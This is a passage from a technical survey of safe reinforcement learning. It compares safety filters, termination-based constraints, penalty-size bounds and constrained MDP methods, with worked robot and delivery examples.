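If the filter is active during training, the penalty also doesn't have to outweigh any reward from unsafe actions, because those actions are never carried out. The agent could have proposed the corrected action itself, with the same result and no penalty. In theory, any positive weight $\alpha$ is therefore enough to make an optimal policy propose only safe actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument but add that the weight affects the result in practice, and their experiment shows by how much.

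In one experiment, agents trained to fly a simulated quadrotor in a figure of eight. The position limit was slightly tighter than the figure, so perfect tracking would break the constraint. The highest possible return was 250. The standard agents trained without a filter and received either no penalty or a constant one for each violation. The others trained with the filter and the correction penalty, and began every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe.

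| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Standard, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the best correction penalty beat the best violation penalty by 2%, which is small next to standard deviations of about 14. The returns differed far more without the filter. Agents trained with weights of 0.1 and 1 had come to rely on the filter and could barely fly without it, while those trained with weights of 10 and above kept their return. Every agent broke the constraints without the filter, though larger weights led to fewer violations.

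Agents trained with the filter broke the constraints in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for the standard agents. This reduction came mainly from the filter, since the rate was the same for all four values of $\alpha$. The filter needs a model of the robot, and it made each training step about five times slower in this simulation.

### Ending the episode after a violation

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and end the episode at a safety violation, as Berducci and Grosu do, so the agent collects no further reward. For training inside a learned simulator, they describe a harsher variant in which the agent enters a state it can't leave and receives a penalty $-C$ at every step.

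Ending an episode when the agent violates a constraint can make learning difficult. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that it prevented their unfiltered agents from converging. An untrained agent violates constraints almost constantly, so its episodes end before it can learn to recover.

*CaT* (2024), short for Constraints as Terminations, softens the cut-off for legged robots. A violation ends the future reward only with some probability, which grows with the size of the violation. The simulator doesn't reset, and the robot goes on moving and can practise getting back within its limits. At each step, the method works as follows:

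1. For each constraint $i$, such as a limit on joint torque, compute the excess $c_i^+ = \max(0, c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the measured quantity minus its allowed value.
2. Divide the excess by $c_i^{\max}$, a moving average of the largest excess in each recent batch of experience, and cap the result at 1. This puts torques, speeds and angles on one scale.
3. Multiply by $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for this constraint.
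4. Take the largest result over all constraints as the termination probability $\delta$.
5. Multiply the current reward by $1 - \delta$, and give the learning algorithm $\delta$ in place of the usual 0/1 signal that an episode has ended, so that it scales down the estimated future reward too.

The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} (1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

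in which the product is the probability that the reward stream has survived up to step $t$.

Suppose $p^{\max}$ is 0.25 and $c^{\max}$ is 10 km/h for the speeding car. Drive A has excesses of 3, 4 and 5 km/h, which give termination probabilities of 0.075, 0.1 and 0.125 and leave 73% of the later reward. Drive B has one excess of 10 km/h, which gives a termination probability of 0.25 and leaves 75%. The method therefore treats the two drives as about equally bad.

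Constraints with $p^{\max} = 1$ are called hard, and those with a lower value soft. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used both kinds for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. The hard constraints covered falls, dangerous impacts and contact with any part other than the feet. The soft ones covered joint speeds, torques and foot slippage, and their $p^{\max}$ rose from 5% to 25% during training so that the robot did not become overly cautious early on. They describe soft constraints as strong preferences and expect some violations to remain, because training still favours a violation when the extra reward outweighs the small termination probability. Since $\delta$ depends only on the worst violation at each step, a robot well over its torque limit can also slightly exceed its speed limit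 without raising $\delta$.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also write that hard constraints allow no trade-off against the task. That is true when the robot can foresee a violation and most of its reward is still ahead, but not when the violation is only a risk. If a collision ends the delivery robot's episode before it delivers the parcel, the routes are worth 9, 7.84 and 6, as under multiplication, and the robot takes the short one.

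The result depends on how much reward is still to come. Suppose an episode is an endless series of deliveries with a discount factor of 0.99, and the first collision ends all reward. Always taking the short route is then worth about 83, the middle route 263 and the long route 600, so the robot now takes the long route, although neither the streets nor the rule has changed. Termination acts as a penalty equal to the reward still ahead, so the discount factor and the length of an episode, which designers usually choose for other reasons, also determine how safely the robot acts. Near the end of a fixed-length episode, the robot loses almost no reward by committing a violation.

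### When termination cancels a penalty

Rewards for robots usually include penalties unrelated to the constraints, for example for using power or moving jerkily. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that termination weakens these penalties as well. Write the reward as $r^+ - w\psi$, where $r^+$ is the task reward, $\psi$ the power used and $w$ its weight. After the scaling, the agent receives

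$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,w\psi$$

so a larger violation makes the power cheaper. In a hard violation, $\delta$ is 1 and the power is free. The two quantities tend to rise together, because a leg that exceeds its torque limit also draws a lot of power. The penalty is therefore weakest just when the robot is using the most.

This can make a violation the best action. Suppose a robot early in training earns 0.1 per step for the task and loses 0.6 to penalties. Its net reward is −0.5 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its expected return is −50. A hard violation on the first step gives a return of zero instead, so the robot learns to fall over immediately.

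Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues make the broader claim that the formulation creates an incentive to violate a constraint whenever a penalised quantity is tied to the constrained one. There is no such incentive if the total reward is positive at every step, because multiplying it by $1 - \delta$ can then only lower the return. The multiplication still distorts the comparison between ways of moving, since it makes wasteful violations look better than they should.

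An earlier robot-parkour method, *SoloParkour* (2024), kept rewards from going negative by adding a bonus of 0.5 for every step and raising any total below zero to zero. This removes the incentive to fall over, but once the total reaches zero, the agent can't distinguish bad movements from worse ones. The 2026 remedy rewrites every penalty as a bounded reward for the opposite behaviour, replacing $-w\psi$ with $w\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ sets the scale. For power, $\mu$ is half the nominal peak, so the robot gets the full bonus at zero power, 37% of it at half the peak and 14% at the peak. Every term is now positive, and a violation can only reduce the return. However, a robot standing still collects the whole power bonus, so the task reward has to be large enough to get it moving.

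The trained robot reached its target positions with a mean error of 3.22 centimetres, had no hard violations, and spent up to ten times less time in soft violations than a robot trained without constraints. These results support the system as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the positive rewards, for which the algebra is the main argument.

Step 2 of the method has a separate weakness in tasks with several phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while gripping, but it has to move at about 0.1 during the approach. The approach therefore exceeds the limit by 0.09 in every batch, and that excess becomes the scale. A dangerous excess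 of 0.01 during the grip is then only 0.11 of the scale, so with a $p^{\max}$ of 0.25 the termination probability is about 0.03.

They split the constraint into a loose limit of 0.08, which always applies, and a strict limit of 0.01, which applies only during contact and has its own scale. The same excess then produces a termination probability of about 0.5. The split alone would have raised the probability to about 0.25, but they also doubled $p^{\max}$ for the strict limit. The final policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

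### Why designers still choose these methods

Fixed penalties and terminations work with standard learning algorithms. With PPO, they need only its usual value function, the network that estimates future reward, whereas constrained methods typically add one for each cost. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues say they use terminations to avoid these extra networks, unstable training and the tuning of adjustable multipliers. Training the spacecraft's policy with eleven constraints took about 50 minutes on one desktop computer. According to *LoComposition* (2026), other researchers have also extended stochastic terminations to algorithms that reuse stored experience from earlier policies. By contrast, the multiplicative methods need a safety critic, and correction penalties need a filter.

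A second advantage is that the designer can't set a limit that no policy can meet. If every route through a city carried a collision risk of at least 1%, no policy could meet a limit of 0.5%, and an algorithm that raised its multiplier until the limit was met would keep raising it forever. With a fixed penalty, there is always a best available policy. The drawback is that the robot will drive no matter how high the risk is.

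A simpler algorithm doesn't necessarily mean less work for the designer. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained controllers for several legged robots with explicit constraints and had to tune only one reward coefficient. Engineers can read a torque limit off a data sheet, whereas they have to find a penalty weight for torque by trial and error. Terminations keep part of this benefit, because the designer still enters the torque limit in physical units. But no data sheet gives a value for $p^{\max}$, and the method has no setting for how often the robot may exceed the limit.

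## How large a penalty must be

The delivery robot takes the collision-free long route when the weight is above 100, but finding that threshold required knowing the reward and risk of every route. A cruder calculation needs less information and still gives a large enough weight.

Suppose that at least one policy never violates the constraint, that there is no discounting, and that the agent loses $K$ once in any episode with a violation. Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest expected return of any policy, and let $\eta$ be the smallest violation probability among the policies that violate at all. A violating policy can earn at most $D$ more than the safe one, and it loses at least $K\eta$ on average in penalties. It is therefore worse than the safe policy whenever

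$$K\eta > D, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad K > \frac{D}{\eta}.$$

For the three routes, $D$ is 10 − 6 = 4 and $\eta$ is 0.02, so the bound is 4/0.02 = 200. This is twice the penalty needed, because the bound combines the short route's reward with the middle route's risk, and no route has both.

The designer can ignore policies that choose at random when working out $\eta$, even though such policies can have arbitrarily small collision probabilities. A robot that takes the middle route once in a thousand deliveries, and otherwise the long one, collides with a probability of only 0.00002. But its penalised return is a weighted average of the two routes' penalised returns, so it can't exceed the higher of them. If the task has finitely many states and actions, only finitely many fixed policies remain, so $\eta$ is above zero and some finite penalty is enough.

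### Where the simple bound fails

The bound becomes useless when $\eta$ is tiny. If running the chemical plant one degree hotter causes an explosion once in ten million batches, the penalty has to be ten million times the range of yields. To calculate that penalty, the designer would also have to know the explosion risk, which is hard to measure because explosions are so rare.

With continuous controls, $\eta$ can be zero, and then there may be no sufficient penalty. Suppose the robot can exceed its safe speed by any amount $x$, which earns it $x$ more reward and causes a collision with probability $x^2$. With a penalty weight of $K$, the best choice is $x = 1/(2K)$, which gives a collision probability of $1/(4K^2)$. A weight of 5 gives one collision in a hundred deliveries and a weight of 50 gives one in ten thousand. No weight reduces the probability to zero, because the risk shrinks faster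 than the reward as $x$ decreases, so a small enough excess always increases the expected return.

Discounting weakens the penalty for late violations. If a violation can come as late as step $T$, the expected loss may be only $K\eta\gamma^T$, so the bound rises to $D/(\eta\gamma^T)$, where $D$ is now the range of discounted returns. For a violation 100 steps away, the extra factor $1/\gamma^T$ is 2.7 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and nearly 38,000 when it is 0.9.

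In some tasks, no policy is perfectly safe. If the long route had a collision probability of 0.01, no penalty could prevent all collisions. A large enough penalty could still make the robot choose the least dangerous route, but the required size would depend on the difference in risk between routes. The middle route would be only 0.01 riskier than the long one, so the bound would be 4/0.01 = 400.

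### Safe value functions

In a deterministic system, the same action in the same state always has the same result. So a fixed policy that starts from a given state either certainly violates the constraint or never does, which means $\eta$ is 1 and only discounting can weaken the penalty. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a finite penalty is enough in such systems and gave a formula for it.

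They use the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. The car that can no longer stop before the wall is outside the kernel. Their main condition is that outside the kernel, failure follows within at most $T_f$ steps, whatever the agent does. Without this condition, an agent could postpone the failure until discounting had made the penalty negligible. In discrete time, any penalty above the following threshold is enough:

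$$K^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\, r_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{leave}} - r_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the most reward the agent could collect outside the kernel before it fails, where $r_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available there. In the second term, $r_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any action that does not lead to a viable state, and $r_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for one that does. $V_{\min}$ is the return of the best safe policy from the least favourable viable state. The formula compares the most the agent could gain by failing with the least it could gain by staying safe, and multiplies the difference by $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ to make up for discounting.

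Any penalty above the threshold gives the penalised problem the same optimal policies as the constrained one. To compute the threshold, the designer needs the longest time to failure, bounds on the rewards inside and outside the kernel, and $V_{\min}$. $V_{\min}$ depends on the solution to the constrained problem, but the designer can instead assume the lowest possible reward at every step, which results in a larger penalty. Massiani and colleagues concede that these inputs are often difficult to obtain.

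One of their examples is a robot that drives along a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but earns 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end, and it breaks when it hits the floor. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discounting time scale of 1, their formula requires a penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 295 if it takes 5. They conclude that if one unsafe state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. A car, for example, should lose reward when it can no longer stop, before it crashes.

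The rewards for the task matter just as much. In a second example, a simulated satellite controls its distance from a planet with a thruster and has to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest sufficient penalty for three rewards meant to keep it near a distance of 10:

| Reward per step | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at a distance of 10, otherwise 0 | none |
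| 1 anywhere between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, minus a charge for thrust | 136 |

A satellite can earn the first reward only if it is already safe. Under the second, a satellite speeding towards the planet still earns reward on the way. Under the third, slowing down to avoid a crash requires thrust and a period at high speed, both of which reduce the reward, so some safe states are worth less than unsafe ones until the penalty is large. The discount factor of 0.6 also makes these numbers larger, because a crash nine steps away counts only about a hundredth as much as an immediate one.

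The proof doesn't cover random disturbances or value estimates from neural networks. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with disturbances as long as the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance does. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough with a neural network, where learning a low value for unsafe states can also lower the estimates for safe ones.

The result does not hold, even in deterministic systems, under the common technique of adding a bonus for randomness, known as entropy, to the reward. Soft actor-critic does this, with a weight on the bonus called the temperature. The best policy then gives every action a nonzero probability, which shrinks as the action's value falls. In a choice between a safe action and an unsafe one worth 10 less, the unsafe action has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 1 and about 12% at a temperature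 of 5.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues proved in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that with this bonus, no finite penalty rules out violations, but a large enough one pushes the probability of unsafe actions below any chosen level. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in every state is safe, so a designer can train with the bonus and then deploy a robot that always takes the most likely action. In their test on a small grid with a cliff, the required penalty rose with the temperature.

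### ROSARL and unavoidable risk

For tasks in which some risk is unavoidable, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the agent as safe as the task allows. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their setting has no discounting, and every unsafe state ends the episode. Instead of subtracting a penalty from the usual reward, they replace the reward for entering an unsafe state with a value below

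$$-\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\frac{L}{\Delta}$$

and also below $r_{\min}$, the lowest ordinary reward. $L$, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, from any state and under any policy that is certain to finish. $\Delta$, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, find the starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and then take the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The formula has the same structure as $D/\eta$, since returns can differ by at most about $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})L$, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in risk.

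In a four-state example, each step gives a reward of −1, the unsafe end is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away. Without randomness, the agent heads for the unsafe end unless the reward for entering it is below −2. As the agent's moves become less reliable, controllability falls and the necessary penalty grows. Once safe and unsafe outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does, controllability is zero and no penalty can make the agent safer.

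Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state the converse, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The delivery robot is a counterexample. If a collision ends the delivery and replaces its reward, their formula gives −200, but the long route is already optimal at any value below −92. Taken literally, their definition makes controllability zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so a second collision-free route would make the penalty infinite unless such pairs are left out.

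Computing the formula exactly would require the failure probability and duration of every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm instead tracks the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates so far, and uses the difference between the lowest and highest value estimates as the penalty. It needs no prior knowledge of the task, but it sets controllability to 1, which is correct only when the task has no randomness. They argue that in random tasks the penalty will still grow with each accidental failure, because failures lower the value estimates. In a grid with lava, the learned penalty grew as they made the agent's moves less reliable, but this does not prove that it reached the theoretical bound.

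They also tested the method on a harder version of a Safety Gym task. A simulated robot drives to a goal, and touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, a standard learning algorithm, TRPO, earned high returns but often hit hazards. Two constrained algorithms did the same, even with their cost limit set to zero. TRPO with the estimated penalty hit hazards far less often but earned a lower return. Because the two TRPO versions differed only in the penalty, the experiment is good evidence that a penalty of 1 was too small here.

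### Penalties on predicted risk

The reward can also include a penalty at every step for the risk of a later violation. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to predict the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and subtract $K$ times that probability from the reward.

They derive a lower bound on $K$ by comparing two extreme episodes of $H$ steps. The first ends in an unsafe state but earns the highest reward at every step. It pays no penalty until step $m$, when the predicted risk passes a threshold $q$, and at least $Kq$ per step from then on. The second is safe but earns the lowest reward throughout. For the safe episode to come out ahead,

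$$K > \frac{(1-\gamma^H)\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{q\,\gamma^{m}\,(1-\gamma^{H-m})}.$$

To find $m$, they assume that the risk rises linearly from its starting value $p_0$ to 1 at the violation, so that $m$ is about $H(q-p_0)/(1-p_0)$. The designer therefore needs to know the reward range, the discount factor, the length of unsafe episodes and the starting risk, and must choose the threshold $q$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward range of 1, a starting risk of zero and the threshold of 0.9 used in their experiments, the bound is about 18 for episodes of 100 steps and nearly 15,000 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

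The straight line is a strong assumption, since a robot that walks steadily and then trips has almost no risk until the last moment. The derivation also assumes that safe episodes receive no penalties, which requires a perfect classifier. With a weight of 18, a false alarm of 0.1 subtracts 1.8 per step, more than the full range of the reward. A weight large enough for the bound may therefore also discourage safe behaviour.

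Zhang and Guo start with a smaller weight and raise it whenever a violation occurs at an episode length that requires a larger one. They don't need to know $H$ beforehand, but the agent has to violate the constraint to find it. On four simulated robots that had to avoid falling, with only three runs per robot, the method earned higher returns with fewer violations than two constrained methods. The experiment doesn't test the bound itself, because the method also ended episodes early when the predicted risk passed 0.9.

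### What an oversized penalty does

In all these results, a penalty can be far above the threshold without changing the best policy. A designer who doesn't know the threshold may therefore pick a huge penalty, but this does harm during learning. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists picking a huge penalty and estimating the penalty from experience among the practical options.

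Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its depot for a reward of zero. Suppose also that it at first collides in one delivery out of ten on every route. With a weight of 50, even the long route is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so the robot keeps driving and can improve. With a weight of 200, the short route is worth −10 and the long one −14. The robot then learns to stay in the depot, where it gets no practice, and may never learn to drive the long route without a collision.

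*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the same dilemma, in which low collision penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. In its maze task, an agent gains 10 for reaching the target and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle. Small penalties for time and distance add up to less than 4 if it stands still for the full 100 steps. An untrained agent that crashes in half its attempts and never reaches the target loses more than 5 on average by moving, so it does better by standing still. Pham and colleagues did not vary the collision penalty, so their experiments don't measure the effect of its size. Instead, they trained a second network to block dangerous actions, and with it the agent earned higher rewards at both the start and the end of training.

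Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty in a small lava grid. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. They set the reward for entering the lava to values between −5 and 0 and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Small penalties led to policies that ended in the lava, while large ones made the agent take longer to settle on a policy. The learned penalty was a good compromise between the two. This is direct evidence that large penalties slow learning, but it comes from a tiny grid, and the largest penalty was only five times the goal reward.

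Large penalties also make returns noisier. If two ways of driving both cause collisions in 2% of deliveries, the penalty alone gives each delivery's return a standard deviation of about $0.14K$, which is 14 for a weight of 100 and 140 for a weight of 1,000. At the larger weight, it takes about a hundred times as many deliveries to tell which of the two earns slightly more reward. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a constrained learning algorithm, warns that large penalty coefficients can lead to overly conservative behaviour and amplify the variance of the gradient, the estimated direction in which to change the policy. A neural network that has to represent values near −1,000 may also blur differences of 1 or 2 between safe actions. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

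An agent can do nothing because that is the best policy, not because it learned poorly. If every route had a collision probability of at least 0.01, with the long route at exactly that level, staying in the depot would be the best policy for any weight above 600. It would also be the only way to meet the designer's demand for no collisions. Other settings can also produce an idle agent. In *Viability of Future Actions*, a simulated one-legged robot with a penalty of 500 for falling sometimes learned to stand still, but this happened as Massiani and colleagues raised the temperature, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty's size.

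### "Never" and "at most this often"

A fixed penalty suits a constraint that the agent must never violate, if some safe policy can do the task and failure soon follows the mistake that causes it. The designer can then set the penalty higher than necessary without changing the best policy, though the excess mainly lengthens training. Rewards available only in safe states reduce the necessary penalty. Long delays before failure and tiny differences in risk increase it, eventually making training impractical.

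When a constraint allows violations up to a set rate, too large a penalty is no longer harmless, because it can make the agent more cautious than the constraint requires. If the delivery robot is allowed five collisions per hundred deliveries, a penalty weight below 25 leads to ten and a weight just above 25 leads to two. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either stay safe for no reward or take a reward and then fail. The limit allows it to take the reward with a probability of 0.1. The agent always takes the reward if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good, so nothing leads the learner to choose 0.1 rather than 1.

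There is a kind of penalty that handles such limits. It applies to the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, so a policy within the limit pays nothing:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] - K\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves for convex problems that this objective has the same solutions as the constrained problem once $K$ exceeds the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of penalty for several costs at once, with a weight at least as large as the largest multiplier. These results depend on the penalty having a corner at zero. A squared excess adds almost no penalty just above the limit, as with the small excess of speed in the earlier example. Smooth penalties therefore typically become exact only as their weight goes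 to infinity, according to *CSPO*.

This penalty can't be part of an ordinary reward, because a single step or episode isn't enough to tell whether the policy's average cost is above the limit. The learning algorithm has to estimate the expected cost separately from the return and compare it with $d$.

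## Keeping violations as a separate criterion with a limit

An algorithm that estimates expected cost separately from the return and compares it with a limit is solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$ to an ordinary decision process:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

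A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy needs to depend only on the present state, but it may have to choose actions at random. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit this basic result to Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

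Suppose the delivery robot may have at most five collisions per hundred deliveries. If it always takes the same route, the best one within this limit is the middle route, which earns 8. If it instead picks at random, taking the short route in 37.5% of deliveries and the middle route in the rest, it collides in exactly 5% of deliveries and earns 8.75 on average. Kushwaha and colleagues mention random policies in connection with several constraints, but in this example a random policy earns more even with only one.

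This solution comes from a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the shares of the three routes, and in a larger task they are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. The method requires a known model and a moderate number of states, so most of the algorithms below learn from experience instead.

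### What the limit can apply to

Expected total cost is only one of the quantities a designer can limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms of constraint, of which three matter most here:

| Limited quantity | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\big] \le d$ |
| Violation probability | $\Pr(\text{unsafe state at least once}) \le d$ |
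| Cost at every step | $\Pr(c_t \le d) = 1$ for every $t$ |

The costs have their own discount factor, $\gamma_c$. The earlier driving policy has a violation probability of 0.1 and an expected 0.3 violating steps, so it meets a limit of 0.2 on the probability but not on the expected number of steps. It also fails a rule that allows no speeding at any step.

The survey lists 23 algorithms for expected total cost and at most eight for any other form. One reason is that expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so standard learning methods can estimate it. But of the 18 algorithms in this group that learn by acting, only one guarantees safety during training. Limiting the expected total also allows harmless episodes to offset a few disastrous ones, so some designers limit the tail of the cost distribution instead.

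Violation probability is harder to handle directly, and most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One method in the survey limits the expected number of violations instead, and another assumes the system's dynamics are linear and known. Limits at every step suit quantities such as joint torque or radiation dose, where exceeding the limit once can do lasting damage. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, designers often enforce these limits with external mechanisms such as safety filters.

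### Geibel and Wysotzki's method

Geibel and Wysotzki preferred capping the probability of an explosion to giving it a large negative reward. They call the probability of a violation the risk, $\rho$, and prove that an agent can learn it in the same way as the expected return.

In their setting, an episode ends as soon as the agent enters an error state, such as an exploded plant. They add one extra state after the end of the episode. Moving there from an error state costs 1, and every other step costs 0. Without discounting, the total cost of an episode is therefore 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise. The average of a quantity that is 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise is $\rho$, so

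$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Before an error, the risk of a state is the average risk of the states that may follow it, so the agent can update its estimate after every step. The proof holds only if the episode ends at the first violation. If a robot kept driving after a collision, the sum would count collisions, and the designer would have to record whether one had already happened.

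To respect a limit $\omega$ on the risk, Geibel and Wysotzki combine it with the expected return $V$:

$$V_\xi = \xi V - \rho$$

The weight $\xi$ belongs to the return, not the risk. The algorithm searches for it as follows:

1. Set $\xi$ to 0, so that the agent ignores the reward and learns the safest policy it can find. If this policy exceeds $\omega$, the limit is probably out of reach.
2. Raise $\xi$ a little and continue learning from the old estimates.
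3. Stop when the risk in a relevant starting state exceeds $\omega$, and keep the best policy that stayed within it.

With a limit of 0.05, the delivery robot takes the long route until $\xi$ reaches 0.01 and the middle route until $\xi$ reaches 0.04. The robot then switches to the short route, which breaks the limit, so the algorithm returns the middle route. The algorithm cannot find the random mixture worth 8.75, because Geibel and Wysotzki consider only fixed policies. They chose this restriction for efficiency and to keep the agent's behaviour predictable.

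### The grid and the feed tank

Their first test was a 6-by-6 grid with eleven error states along the left and bottom edges. It had two goals, one beside these edges and one in the far corner. Reaching either goal earned a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the agent preferred a nearby goal. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. The risk could be at most 0.13 from every square outside the error states.

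A policy that maximised only the return earned 0.46 on average but exceeded the limit when started from two of the squares. The safest policy met the limit everywhere and earned 0.442. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two that also met the limit everywhere. The first two policies' returns differ by only 0.018, so the grid illustrates how the search works but not how much return it can gain.

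The second test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best at a flow of 0.8, and the reward at each of 16 steps was minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The tank's level had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, although the inflow varied at random around an average that fell from 1.8 to 0.2 during an episode. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results with those of Li and colleagues (2002), who had solved the problem analytically by assuming linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. The table gives the total squared deviation, so lower is better.

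| Controller | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The last controller did best at both limits, but it could react to the tank level, while the two schedules fixed every action in advance. The learned schedule did better than the other schedule at the looser limit and worse at the tighter one. The learning method is useful mainly because it also works where the analytical assumptions fail. In a harder version, which also limited two concentrations in the tank, the lowest risk the algorithm found was 6.2%. An operator who wanted a risk of 5% would have learned at step 1 that this controller could not provide it.

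In the tank example, the risk of violation is also different from uncertainty in the return. A constant flow of 0.8 always earns the best possible return, even if the tank overflows, so the return has no variance. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier risk-averse algorithm that guards against poor returns, and changing its risk setting made no difference to the result.

### Why separate discounting matters

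Dividing the weighted criterion by $\xi$ gives

$$\frac{\xi V - \rho}{\xi} = V - \frac{1}{\xi}\,\rho,$$

which is a return minus a penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that if the return and the risk have the same discount factor, their weighted criterion has the same optimal fixed policies as a reward of $-1/\xi$ for entering an error state. In the tank task, which used no discounting, the algorithm was in effect lowering an ordinary penalty until the risk reached the limit.

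This equivalence no longer holds when the reward and the risk have different discount factors. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty 50 steps ahead keeps only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its weight. If a policy causes an explosion after 50 steps in one run out of five, its undiscounted risk is 0.2, but its discounted risk is only about 0.001, so it would pass a limit of 0.01. On the grid, Geibel and Wysotzki therefore discounted the reward but not the risk.

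A single reward could reproduce this combination of discounted rewards and undiscounted errors only with a penalty that grows over time, to about 194 times its initial size after 50 steps. The agent would also have to observe the time, because the best action in a given square would depend on it. The method with a separate risk criterion has the same difficulty. After 20 steps, a reward counts only 12% as much as at the start, while an error still counts in full, so the agent should become more cautious as the episode goes on. A policy that observes only the current square cannot do this, and the algorithm may keep switching between policies instead of converging.

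Geibel and Wysotzki saw such oscillations in preliminary experiments, though mostly between sensible policies. Discounting the risk like the reward prevents the oscillations but underestimates the danger. As a compromise, they suggest learning with the discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising $\xi$. On the grid, this produced the same policy.

### Letting the algorithm adjust the penalty

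Lagrangian methods adjust the weight while the policy is still learning. They are based on the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big),$$

which the policy maximises and the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ minimises. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the agent faces an ordinary penalty with weight $\lambda$. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

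$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \text{step} \cdot (\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

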